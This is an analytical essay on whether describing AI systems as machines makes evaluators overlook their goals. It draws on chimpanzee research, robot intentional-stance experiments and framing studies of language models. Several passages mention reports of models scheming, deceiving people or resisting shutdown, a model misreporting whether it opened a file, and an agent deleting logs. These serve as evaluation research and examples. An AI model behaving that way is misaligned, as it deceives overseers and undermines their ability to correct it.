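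In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro applies the idea of anthropodenial to language models. Like Grzankowski and colleagues, he distrusts dismissals based only on how a system works. He also distinguishes between systems that critics often lump together. He thinks a model that has been through only its initial training has no goals of its own, but an agent with tools, memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing goals. "It's only a language model" is therefore too vague to settle whether a given system has goals.

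The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2005 that the usual methods of psychology are biased against finding humanlike traits in animals. Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, report his view that researchers who would rather miss a trait than wrongly attribute one are choosing one bias over another. Neither error is then a safe default. Sober's remedy was to rely on evidence, and Buckner quotes him as saying that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism."

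Andrews and Huss distinguish between withholding judgment about whether an animal has a trait and declaring that the animal lacks it. Withholding judgment seems more cautious because it makes no false claim. But researchers who call themselves skeptics often assert that animals lack the trait, and if they are wrong, their claim is just as false as the one they were trying to avoid. This distinction also matters for AI evaluations. If a model has a hidden goal, the statement "the model has no hidden goal" is false, while "we found no sign of a hidden goal" can still be true.

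De Waal asked which risk we should take and found "no simple answer." *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that no researcher alone can justify preferring one bias over the other, but that the field benefits when people with opposite biases compete. An institute could apply this by giving the same transcripts to evaluators who are quick to suspect goals and to evaluators who doubt them.

### The warning from ape language

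Chimpanzee research also contains a famous case of people attributing too much to the animals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to criticize research on whether AI models scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, take the danger seriously but think much of the evidence is weak.

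In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes to use human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Francine Patterson reported that a gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. These researchers lived closely with their animals and recorded the most impressive moments, without working out how often combinations like "water bird" would occur by chance.

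Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was at first enthusiastic about teaching chimpanzees to sign. He recorded his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, on video, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence," of 16 signs, was a string of requests for an orange and had no grammatical structure. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funding for such research collapsed.

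Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming, including some reports of models that deceive people or resist shutdown. Researchers present striking examples without saying how common they are, or leave out the control conditions that would rule out a more ordinary explanation, such as a model following its instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as if they had beliefs and desires when the findings don't justify it. They accept that mental terms are often hard to avoid and may be reasonable, but to say that a model deceived someone, for example, researchers should have evidence that it represented the truth while stating something false.

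### Nim's orange and Bimba's attacks

Nim's case is weaker evidence about goals than it may seem. Terrace suspected that apes signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted. Under this explanation, Nim had no grammar but still wanted the orange. The mistake that discredited ape-language research was overestimating an ability, and an observer could correct it while still believing that Nim was trying to get something. The case shows that affectionate observers can misread behavior and prompt the behavior they hope to see. Evaluators could make the same mistakes if they write a test that encourages a model to misbehave.

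Hebb's evidence is consistent with that warning. Written records corrected the staff's memories of Bimba, just as video corrected the impressions of Nim's trainers. The failed experiment at Yerkes also suggests that records may be useless if nobody has an idea of what to look for. Researchers can get such ideas from mental terms and then test them by counting.

The two papers also share a test for mental terms, which is whether they help people predict behavior. Hebb defended the staff's descriptions because they helped people predict what an animal would do. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly when asked. Just as the gangster's crimes on stage don't predict what the actor will do at home, a model's conduct in a contrived scenario may not predict what it does elsewhere. By this test, calling a model a schemer is justified if it helps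 predict the model's behavior in new situations.

Even if a model is like an actor who could play many characters, evaluators should still ask about goals. If the model plays much the same assistant in most conversations, that is the character its users deal with, and evaluators should want to know what it tends to pursue.

Researchers find it harder to agree on how much evidence to demand when a mistake could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reject the idea that the danger of scheming justifies accepting any kind of data as evidence for it, because letting the stakes influence how people read evidence encourages groupthink. They are right that the stakes shouldn't change an estimate of how likely something is, but the stakes can still affect when to take precautions. Someone at Yerkes could have thought Frank was very unlikely to bite and still kept an arm away from the mesh.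 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers broadly agree that the consequences for animals should affect how much evidence a welfare policy requires, but they disagree about how much that should be.

The history of animal research does not favor one warning over the other. Nim's case is a reason to worry about false alarms, but scientists have also missed complex minds that were there. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes how they moved during the twentieth century from an overly cautious denial of such minds to finding them in apes, then in crows and parrots, and later in octopuses and honey bees. Summerfield and colleagues also concede that their analogy is imperfect, because AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable. A skeptical verdict on one model may therefore not hold for its successor, whereas chimpanzees' abilities change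 little from one decade to the next.

This rapid change also makes it hard to judge models as the Yerkes staff judged chimpanzees. Hebb thought laboratory studies had failed to show that people can recognize emotions because the judges saw their subjects only briefly, sometimes in a single picture. He became confident in his own interpretations of chimpanzees only after weeks of observation, and his confidence grew over months. Evaluators may have little more time than that before a new model replaces the one they are testing. But they can run the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which nobody could do with Frank.

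## Robots judged by people who know how they work

People who build robots can explain their machines' behavior by how the machines work, whereas nobody at Yerkes could have explained Bimba's attacks by how her brain worked. Robot builders are therefore more like AI evaluators than the chimpanzee staff were. If step 2 of the argument is right, knowing how a robot works should make people less inclined to explain its behavior by what it wants.

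### The InStance Test

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) designed a test of this readiness, the InStance Test, in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* It consists of 34 short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each story has three photographs of iCub doing something ordinary and a slider between two descriptions. One description gives a mechanical cause, such as calibration or a malfunction, and the other gives a mental cause, such as curiosity or a desire. A story might show iCub knocking a ball off a table, with "misjudged the distance" at one end and "wanted to see it fall" at the other. The slider runs from 0 at the mechanical end to 100 at the mental end, and a participant's score is the average over all the stories.

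*The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) found that the test has a reliable structure. But no story has a correct answer, so a consistent score may not be accurate. The slider also has mechanism and mind at opposite ends. Someone who thinks iCub's program makes it pursue balls believes both descriptions and may well leave the slider in the middle, as would someone who had no idea. Because the test is about explicit beliefs and desires, a participant could also recognize that the robot was heading for the ball and still score low by refusing to call it curious.

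### Roboticists and psychotherapists

*Type of Education Affects Individuals' Adoption of Intentional Stance Towards Robots* (Roselli, Navare and colleagues, 2024) compares roboticists' scores on the test with psychotherapists' scores. The roboticists had a doctorate in robotics or were working towards one. The therapists had finished psychotherapy school or were attending it, so the two groups had spent about as long in education. The analysis included the 12 roboticists and 14 therapists who completed all 34 stories. The roboticists' average score was 36.7 and the therapists' was 51.9 (p = 0.02).

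Step 2 predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few participants its size is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1 point to 28. The researchers also simulated 10,000 studies of the same size, assuming that the averages and spreads they had observed were the true ones, and only 66 percent found a significant difference. So even if the effect is as large as it looked, a repeat of the study would fail to find a significant difference about a third of the time.

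The groups differed in sex and age as well as in their knowledge of robots. All 14 therapists were women, while 9 of the 12 roboticists were men, and the therapists were on average six years older. Roselli and colleagues ran further analyses of sex and age, but these can do little to separate the effect of sex from that of profession, because there were no male therapists and only three female roboticists.

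Therapists also spend their working lives inferring what people think and want. That experience may have raised their scores, so the roboticists' knowledge need not explain the difference. The main comparison has no neutral group, such as accountants, to show which profession was unusual. *The role of prior exposure* (Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2023) offers a rough substitute in its tests of 134 Italian high-school students. Before the researchers taught them anything about robots, the students averaged about 35, close to the roboticists. They were younger and had rated only half of the stories, but their scores suggest that the therapists were the unusual group.

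The brain recordings in the 2024 study also fit this reading. The researchers measured electrical activity for five minutes before the test, while participants rested. Therapists showed more activity in the gamma range, which earlier research had linked to thinking about other minds. The two groups did not differ in the beta range, where the researchers had also predicted a difference. Because nobody was looking at a robot during the recordings, they are better evidence about the groups themselves than about how each group judges machines.

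Even if training in robotics does lower scores, we couldn't conclude that roboticists overlook goals, because nobody has established that the robot in the pictures had any. The stories are fictional, and three photographs of one episode can't show whether iCub would have found another way to the same outcome if something had blocked it. If the robot was only carrying out fixed movements, the roboticists' scores were more accurate than the therapists', though both were too high. The roboticists worked at the Italian Institute of Technology, where the researchers run experiments with iCub, so some of them may have known what the robot could do.

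### A lecture that raised the scores

The high-school study tested the effect of knowledge more directly, by teaching students about robots. The students were 18 or 19 and came from art schools and from scientific or technical schools. They rated half of the picture stories, attended a 45-minute lecture on how robots work and what people use them for, and then rated the other half. The lecture ended with two videos of the same scene, in which iCub watches films with a person. The first shows what the person sees, and the second shows an experimenter in another room controlling the robot's speech and movements.

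The researchers wanted to make clear that a robot is a machine with no will of its own, and they expected scores to fall. Scores rose instead, from 34.5 to 41.7 among the art students and from 35.0 to 41.8 among the others. The scores of the 37 students from schools with a technical curriculum rose from 39.8 to 53.9, slightly above the therapists' average.

One explanation the researchers consider is that people come to like what is familiar, and so treat it more like one of their own group. Another is that the students attributed the robot's behavior to a hidden operator. To check this, the researchers compared stories in which iCub is with a person to stories in which it is alone, and found that scores rose for both. This doesn't rule out the hidden operator explanation, because students who had just learned that people control robots from another room could imagine an operator in any story,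 and would then have credited the operator with a mind rather than the robot.

The rise may also have nothing to do with the lecture. No control group rated both halves of the test without attending the lecture, and the stories in the second half may be easier to explain by desires. The result is therefore poor evidence that learning about robots makes people see more mind in them, though it does make it harder to believe that any reminder of a robot's machinery makes them see less.

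### Telling children that a robot wants nothing

A much larger effect appeared when an adult told children outright what a robot lacks. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) had 144 children aged 8 and 9 each spend about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted each session 14 times. Half of the children, chosen at random, heard about the robot's limits, and the rest heard the same amount of talk about things like fairytales and soccer.

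Children who learned about the robot's limits saw it as much less humanlike. On one scale, children rated whether Nao chooses what it does, can think for itself, can be happy and angry, and knows that it is a robot. Those who had learned about the limits gave an average rating of 1.60 out of 5, compared with 3.53 from the others. They also rated Nao as less alive (1.79 compared with 2.95), but they trusted it only slightly less and felt about as close to it as the other children did.

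Much of this difference may come from children repeating what an adult had just told them. The experimenter said that Nao can't "choose what to do" and that robots "don't want anything themselves," and an interviewer then asked the children whether Nao chooses what it does. Van Straten and colleagues noticed the overlap and included a second scale, with items such as "Nao is a kind of person." Children who had heard the remarks averaged 2.22 on that scale, compared with 3.53 for the other children, so the remarks probably also affected answers to questions they hadn't directly addressed.

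This experimenter explicitly denied that the robot wanted anything, whereas machine framing leaves out what a system wants. Van Straten and colleagues describe three earlier studies that came closer to machine framing. In one, children watched someone program a robot and learned how it worked, and they still credited it with feelings and free will. In another, children's ratings didn't depend on whether an adult introduced the robot as a machine or as a friend. Van Straten and colleagues suspect these studies found no effect because the researchers explained the robot's machinery without addressing its mind. Children can believe both that people built a robot and that it has thoughts of its own. However, the earlier studies relied on group discussions, open-ended interviews or yes-or-no questions, which may have been too crude to detect a change.

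If van Straten and colleagues are right, telling children that a robot is a machine does little by itself to change their ratings of it. Their ratings fall when someone goes on to conclude that the machine can't want anything. An evaluator who hears only how a language model works might likewise draw no conclusion about its goals, which would be a problem for step 2.

The children also saw some good evidence that Nao's behavior didn't adjust to a change in circumstances. When the experimenter turned Nao to face the wrong way, it still pointed to where the child should have been. When she asked a child to give Nao an unexpected answer, such as "pizza," it couldn't respond properly. Putting a bed in front of a linen cart is the same kind of test. A child who lowered a rating after seeing these tests had learned something about Nao. Even the experimenter found mental terms hard to avoid, and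 explained the failed gesture by saying that Nao "wanted to point to you."

Most of the children never noticed that a research assistant was operating the robot from a distance. The experimenter had told them that the computer inside Nao determined everything the robot did. A child who believed her was right to deny that the robot made choices, but overlooked the person who was choosing some of its actions.

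### A robot that pays for parking

Adults may be quicker to look for motives when a robot could be cheating them. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked 664 Americans to imagine driving through an unfamiliar part of a city, looking for a parking spot. Someone or something at the roadside calls out that a spot is available. For half of the participants, the offer also included $10 to park there, with no explanation. "Phantom costs" are the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer seems too good.

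Each participant saw a picture of one of six agents. Five were robots, ranging in human-likeness from Jibo, which scores 1.44 out of 100 in a database of robots, to Geminoid, an android copy of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. The sixth was Ishiguro himself. Lebrun and colleagues expected people to suspect the humanlike agents of ulterior motives and to assume that a machine-like robot offering money had made an error.

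The bonus raised suspicion from 3.10 to 4.55 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 1.15 standard deviations, and made participants less likely to say they would park there. It raised suspicion even when the robot looked like a machine. Jibo, Sanbot, Nao and Romeo, the four robots that looked least human, drew less suspicion overall than Geminoid or the man, but the effect of the bonus did not differ significantly among the six agents.

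Participants also explained in their own words why the agent had made the offer. When a robot added the bonus, more of them mentioned what it believed, wanted or intended, and fewer mentioned its programming or a malfunction. Lebrun and colleagues conclude that, in this sense, the bonus led people to attribute more mind to the robots. Yet ratings of how rational, self-reliant, intelligent and intentional the agents were fell slightly, from 4.44 to 4.14, or by 0.23 standard deviations. Someone who looked only at those ratings would have concluded that participants saw less of a mind in the agents, even though participants had become more suspicious of them.

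This complicates step 5, which assumes that lower ratings lead to missed goals. A participant might rate the robot as less intelligent because offering money for parking is strange, and still think it had a goal.

A driver could be suspicious of the offer because of the parking spot, without seeing a goal in the robot. Two of the four questions behind the suspicion score were about the agent's intentions and hidden reasons, but the other two were about whether something was wrong with the spot. Some participants also imagined a person operating the robot by remote control, and the more suspicious they were of the robot and its offer, the more they suspected that person. It matters to an evaluator whether a hidden motive belongs to an AI system or to someone using it.

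### Less mind but more intent

*Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) seems at first to report the opposite of what Lebrun and colleagues found. Its three experiments tested whether people see more of a mind in a robot that harms someone. One theory holds that people see anyone who does something morally significant, good or bad, as capable of planning and acting. Research on dehumanization suggests instead that observers deny wrongdoers some mental capacities.

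In the first experiment, 125 participants read about an old man who trips and a caregiver robot that either attacks him or fails to support him. They credited the attacking robot with less agency. In the second, 112 people saw a picture of a robot swinging a club at the man, reaching out to help him or doing nothing. Their ratings of the robot's agency did not differ significantly, but they rated the attacker lower on feeling than the helper. In the third, 129 people watched an animation in which either a robot or a human kicked the man in the back or ran to help him. They rated both kinds of attacker lower than the helpers on agency, feeling and consciousness.

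Swiderska and Küster also asked participants whether the act was accidental or intentional. In both the pictures and the animations, they judged the attacks more intentional than the help. The same pattern appears in the parking study, where one rating of the agent went down while suspicion about its conduct went up.

| What changed | Rating of the agent's mind | Judgment of what it did |
|---|---|---|
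| Parking offer, without and then with $10 (Lebrun and colleagues) | Rational, intelligent, intentional: 4.44 to 4.14 | Suspicion: 3.10 to 4.55 |
| Picture of a robot helping, compared with attacking (Swiderska and Küster) | Agency: no significant difference | Intentional: 4.71 to 5.89 |
| Animation of an agent helping, compared with attacking (Swiderska and Küster) | Agency: lower | Intentional: 4.52 to 6.30 |

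The figures for the parking offers and the animations combine robot and human agents, but neither study found that the effect on these ratings depended significantly on which agent participants saw.

The agency scale helps explain the pattern. Like the scale Gray and colleagues used for the photographs of students, it combined planning with more admirable capacities, here understanding other people and knowing right from wrong. When a robot kicks an old man, observers have reason to rate it lower on those two capacities, but no reason to doubt that it planned the kick.

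The first experiment also contains the most direct test of wording in this group of studies. Half of the stories described only what the robot did, and the other half also described its internal states. The wording had no significant effect on ratings of the robot's mind (p = 0.10) or on whether its behavior seemed intentional (p = 0.67). With about 31 people reading each of the four versions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. A description of actions alone is also closer to the record of separate acts at Yerkes than to an explanation of how a machine works. Even so, the result is some evidence against step 2, since people judged the robot in much the same way whichever description they read.

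### When odd behavior looks like a motive

Lebrun and colleagues contrast their parking robot with a vending machine that gives out more snacks than the customer paid for. Most people would assume the vending machine was broken. One difference is that the extra snacks serve no obvious purpose, while the robot offers the driver money to park in a particular place, so it appears to have a goal. Participants who suspected a motive may have been responding to that, and not just to the strangeness of the offer.

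Lebrun and colleagues think that people look for motives when they could be harmed, and accept mechanical explanations when there is little risk. This is plausible, since a driver who fears a trap needs to know what the other party is after. But the bonus changed both the apparent purpose and the apparent risk, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A vending machine that gave away possibly poisoned snacks would test risk without a deal. A robot that offered a sticker in exchange for parking would test a deal with little risk.

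Whether people read about an attack or watch it may also affect how intentional it seems. Participants who read about the robot's attack gave it an average intention rating of 2.86 on a seven-point scale, nearer to accidental than intentional. Those who watched an animated attacker gave an average of 6.30. The comparison is only suggestive, because different people judged different attacks. But the animation shows a movement directed at the man, while a reader has to imagine how the attack happened and can more easily picture a machine out of control. An evaluator who reads a one-line summary of an incident might also be quicker to assume a fault than one who follows the system's actions step by step.

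Apparent independence may be another cue. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even if that behavior had not directly contributed to the outcome.

None of these cues guarantees a correct judgment. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, found that people inferred attitudes from a robot speaker's behavior, as they did from a human speaker's, even though other people design and program what a robot does. This tendency probably causes false alarms. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat every departure from a machine's design as a fault. The coin-collecting agent, for instance, would have looked broken to anyone who knew only what its designers had intended.

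To tell a fault from an unintended goal, an evaluator has to see what happens when circumstances change. Suppose a robotic linen cart keeps turning up at the hospital kitchen instead of the laundry. A damaged wheel or a wrong line of code could take it there every morning by the same corridor. If someone closes that corridor and the cart reaches the kitchen by the lift, a damaged wheel is no longer a good explanation. A wrong line of code might still explain the behavior, but it would do so by giving the cart the goal of reaching the kitchen.

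## Language models presented as machines

Step 2 is about the effect of thinking of an AI system as a machine. The robot studies mostly compared people who knew different amounts about robots, or changed what a robot did. A more direct test is to describe the same system to different people in different ways and ask them about its mind.

In November 2024, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues recruited 470 American adults who had no background in computer science and said they knew little about AI (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to watch no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as either machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated how capable current language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

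Each video took one of Dennett's three stances. The machine video took the physical stance and explained how a model predicts the next word, by using clues from the text, giving every word in its vocabulary a probability and choosing one of the most likely. The tool video took the design stance and described what people use language models for. The companion video took the intentional stance, and its narrator compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend who cares about you.

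People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. So describing a model as a companion made people see more of a mind in it, but the machine video did not detectably lower ratings below those of people who had watched nothing, as step 2 predicts.

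### Why the ratings had little room to fall

Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups, according to which ratings tended to rise and fall together. "Having intentions" was in the group they call emotional, along with having free will and being self-aware. The average rating for this group was only 1.75 across all participants.

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups | Largest possible fall from the other groups' average |
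|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 | 3.47 |
| Emotional, including intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.12 |

The low average creates a floor effect, so ratings near the bottom of the scale can't fall much further. Suppose seven out of ten people rate a model's intentions at 1 and the other three choose 3. The average is 1.6, and only those three can give a lower rating after watching a video. The other seven may become more convinced that the model intends nothing, but they will still choose 1.

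The companion video raised emotional ratings by 0.53. To lower them by the same amount, the machine video would have had to bring the average down to about 1.09. At that level, participants would have credited language models with intentions and self-awareness about as much as with bodily capacities. The experiment was therefore much better suited to detecting an increase than a decrease.

The machine video also did not detectably lower ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things. A floor effect can't explain this, because these ratings had plenty of room to fall. The result is better evidence against step 2, although reasoning is not the same as having a goal.

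The effect could also have been too small for the study to detect. Chen and colleagues planned for a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, which is about the size of the drop in perceived agency when Gray and colleagues showed participants a student's body as well as the face. With about 117 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about a third of the time. The null result is therefore evidence against a large effect on cognitive ratings, but a small one could easily exist.

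### What the machine video left out

The machine video may also have been a weak form of machine framing. The narrator explained attention, the mechanism by which a model uses context, by asking viewers to complete a sentence about a favorite summer activity. He or she then suggested that they had "paid attention" to certain words and said that attention in language models works similarly. "Paying attention" was one of the 40 capacities that participants rated, so the video may have raised some ratings while lowering others.

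The narrator of the machine video also never said that language models lack intentions. The companion video did make explicit claims about minds, and ended by calling language models "social and intelligent beings." If van Straten and colleagues are right about children and robots, lowering ratings may require an explicit denial that language models have intentions.

Another possibility is that the machine video repeated what people already believed. The group that watched nothing may have thought of language models as machines before the study began. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest a different reason to doubt that explaining language models as machines has much effect. They argue that fluent language is so strongly associated with people that users may respond to a system as if it had a humanlike mind even when they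 know it is computational.

A second experiment, reported in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), also found no effect of machine framing. Whether a news story used an anthropomorphic metaphor or a computational one made no difference to how 529 people rated the minds of language models. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, so ratings of thinking were probably not already too low for the computational metaphor to reduce them.

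These ratings are mixed evidence for step 4, the claim that observers would otherwise credit an AI system with goals. Members of the public readily credit language models with thinking, but many deny that the models have intentions even when nobody has described them as machines. Machine framing can't be the reason these people overlook a goal. The low ratings may also reflect how participants understood the question. Ratings of intentions correlated with ratings of self-awareness and free will, so many participants may have been thinking of conscious intentions. Someone could deny that a model has conscious intentions and still agree that it works toward a goal.

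### Catching contradictions

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised ratings, and the videos' effects did not differ significantly from those nine months earlier. Average ratings for the five cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while those for the five emotional ones, including intentions, barely changed (2.14 and 2.19). The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. But this time they had also selected participants by how often they used AI rather than by how much they said they knew about it, which could explain some of the fall.

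This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one answer, Theta said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then that the government has banned all diving there.

The videos did not significantly change how often participants agreed with Theta overall. But viewers of the machine video agreed with 57 percent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62 percent for all participants, and with 87 percent of the consistent answers, compared with 85 percent. This looks like greater sensitivity to contradictions and not just a higher threshold for believing a model, which should also have lowered agreement with the consistent answers.

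Machine framing might then improve some judgments. An evaluator who thinks of a model as a text predictor may be less easily swayed by its confident tone and quicker to notice contradictions in its account of its own actions. Such contradictions can be evidence of a hidden goal, so an evaluator should investigate if, for example, a model writes that it never opened a file and later describes the file's contents.

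The benefit was small, though. Each participant saw four self-contradictory answers, so a difference of five percentage points amounts to about one extra rejection for every five participants. Rejecting these answers also didn't generally help participants find the correct answer, because the researchers had made contradictory answers correct as often as consistent ones. In the Port Royal example, the answer at the start was correct. Accuracy across all participants was about 45 percent whether or not Theta had contradicted itself. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is usually a better reason to doubt a source.

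The videos' effects on ratings also did not match their effects on decisions, which matters for step 5. The companion video raised ratings of the models' minds but did not significantly change how often participants agreed with Theta. The machine video had no detectable effect on the ratings but changed how people handled contradictory answers. Participants who gave language models higher cognitive ratings tended to agree with Theta more, but the researchers found no such link for the emotional ratings. People have little reason to think about a model's intentions when the question is factual, so this doesn't rule out a link when they are looking for a hidden goal.

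Using Theta also seemed to weaken the effect of the companion video. Viewers who rated language models after using Theta gave them 5.41 for cognitive capacities, compared with 5.83 from viewers who rated them before using it. Evaluators spend far longer with a model than these participants did, and what they see it do may matter more than how someone introduced it.

### Wording and responsibility

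Even the grammar of a sentence can present an AI system as an agent or an instrument. The program is the agent in "The program saved lives by helping doctors" and the instrument in "Doctors saved lives by using the program." *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested the effect of such wording on 122 students. The students read that an AI model called Dr. A.I. had given dangerous health advice and that many patients had ended up in the hospital. One version presented the model as an agent and the other as an instrument. Students then rated how responsible the model, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

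The average ratings did not differ between the two versions. Petersen and Almor considered averages a poor summary, since many students rated the model's responsibility at 0, 50 or 100. In a more suitable analysis, the effect of the wording depended on experience with AI (p = 0.032). Only students with little experience held the model more responsible when the story presented it as an agent.

Petersen and Almor conclude that experience protects people from the influence of wording, because experienced people already have an idea of how AI works. If so, evaluators should be hard to sway, but the evidence is weak. Half of the students rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100, and the average was about 20, so the experienced group mostly had only somewhat more experience than the rest. Students also held the company less responsible when the story presented the model as an agent, and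 this effect was stronger among those with more experience, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experience protected them.

Responsibility is also an indirect measure of perceived goals. A student could hold Dr. A.I. responsible for harming patients without thinking it was trying to harm anyone, or see that it was trying to help and still blame the company for releasing it.

### Autonomous robots and ordinary machines

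Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, measured perceived agency directly and found lower ratings for machines than for robots. Each of their 145 participants read about eight accidents, four involving an "autonomous robot" and four involving a "machine." In one, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod pierces the worker's shoulder. The two versions of the story differed only in whether a fabrication robot or a fabrication machine was moving the rod along the production line.

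On a seven-point scale, participants rated the robots 0.27 points higher on agency than the machines, and blamed them 0.29 points more. In a second experiment with 143 people, the difference in agency was 0.30. Participants rated both robots and machines near the bottom of the scale for feeling, so that measure also had a floor effect. Dawtry and Callan compare the label's influence to stereotyping and dehumanization.

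Of these results, this one is closest to what step 2 predicts, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the experiments had no neutral label, so "autonomous robot" may have raised ratings rather than "machine" lowering them. Second, participants may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the word "autonomous". A reader who knows nothing else about a device has good reason to expect more planning from an autonomous robot than from a machine that might be a simple press.

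Information about a system's abilities affected ratings more than labels did. In a third experiment, Dawtry and Callan described a military robot to 282 people and varied its sensor quality, its navigation and how closely a human supervised it. Ratings of agency were 3.15 for the less capable version and 4.24 for the more capable one, a difference about four times the effect of the label in the first experiment.

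*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger change. In the study, 254 people read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. Half were told that Corion can switch itself on and had decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. The rest were told that it can't act independently. Average ratings of Corion's autonomy were 74.7 out of 100 in the first group and 11.6 in the second. Much of this difference only shows that people understood the text, but ratings of Corion's mind in general also differed, by about 28 points.

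These large changes are not necessarily errors, because the two groups read about systems with different abilities. A description that changed ratings without giving any information about a system's abilities would be better evidence of bias.

### Irony or misunderstanding

Evaluators often have to decide whether an odd piece of behavior was a mistake or had a purpose. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, gave 59 Mandarin speakers a similar problem. Participants read short dialogues. In one, a speaker admits to eating fried chicken all day and the other replies, "You ate so healthily!" Thirty participants believed that a person had written the replies, and 29 believed that the same replies came from an AI companion.

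Participants later went through the dialogues again and explained each reply that didn't fit what came before it. They could choose irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or "others."

| Explanation of the reply | AI companion (29 participants) | Human (30 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 634 | 842 |
| Misunderstanding | 455 | 177 |
| Politeness | 40 | 102 |

Participants were much more likely to see a misunderstanding when they thought the reply came from an AI. Irony remained their most common explanation for the AI's replies, so they were still looking for intent. Rao and colleagues call this a partial intentional stance.

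This result supports step 4 more than the ratings from Chen and colleagues do. When a particular remark made sense as a joke, people usually assumed that the AI meant it as one, even though the public rates language models very low on having intentions in general. This may be partly because irony was one of only a few explanations they were offered. But the contrast suggests that people's answers to a general question about a system's mind are a poor guide to how they will interpret what it does.

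The researchers also recorded brain activity during the first reading, focusing on a late signal that they associate with the effort of rejecting a literal meaning and finding an intended one. The difference in this signal between ironic and literal replies was 0.35 microvolts for the AI and 0.62 for the human, which Rao and colleagues take as further evidence that people attributed less intent to the AI. However, the difference was also smaller among participants who considered AI more trustworthy, and the researchers interpret that as a sign that understanding took less effort. If a smaller difference can mean either less attributed intent or easier understanding, the participants' own explanations are the better evidence.

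We can't conclude that participants were wrong to suspect so many misunderstandings. In the human dialogues, irony was clearly the best explanation, as other readers had rated the ironic replies 6.59 out of 7 for irony. But chatbots sometimes misread what people write, and a participant who had seen this happen had a reason to suspect that the AI had misunderstood. No AI had taken part in the dialogues, so there was no right answer about what it had meant.

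The same difficulty arises when an AI agent deletes a log file. An evaluator who expects such systems to make mistakes may assume the agent misunderstood an instruction, and will often be right. The expectation becomes dangerous if it keeps the evaluator from checking whether the agent also deletes the log when the instruction is clear.

### Judges without expertise and questions without answers

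None of these researchers studied the people who evaluate AI systems. Chen and colleagues excluded anyone with a background in computer science, and most of Petersen and Almor's students had hardly any experience with AI. Dawtry and Callan recruited ordinary internet users, while Rao and colleagues recruited native Mandarin speakers between 18 and 35. The comparison of roboticists and psychotherapists did include experts, but only 12, and they judged pictures of a robot.

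It is unclear how experts would respond. They already know that language models predict words, so a short video about it should have little effect on them. But an evaluator who has spent hours watching an agent work around obstacles may start with a much higher opinion of its planning than the public has. Machine framing could lower that evaluator's rating, even though such an effect was impossible to detect among people whose ratings began near the bottom of the scale.

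The studies also had no correct answers to compare with participants' responses about minds and responsibility. The only questions with known answers were the factual ones that Theta helped with, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. An average rating of 1.62 for intentions and other emotional capacities could be far too low or about right, depending on what participants meant and what the models of the time were like. Researchers can count a low rating as a miss only if they already know the system's goal, perhaps because they trained the system to have it.

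## Shutdown tests and security incidents: how evaluators read motives

According to step 5 of the argument, lower ratings lead evaluators to miss goals when they reach their verdicts. Professional evaluators rarely fill in rating scales, but they publish explanations of why a model misbehaved. They also know far more about language models than the participants in the framing experiments. If knowing how a model works kept people from seeing goals, evaluators should rarely mention goals in these explanations.

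### A shutdown in the middle of a math test

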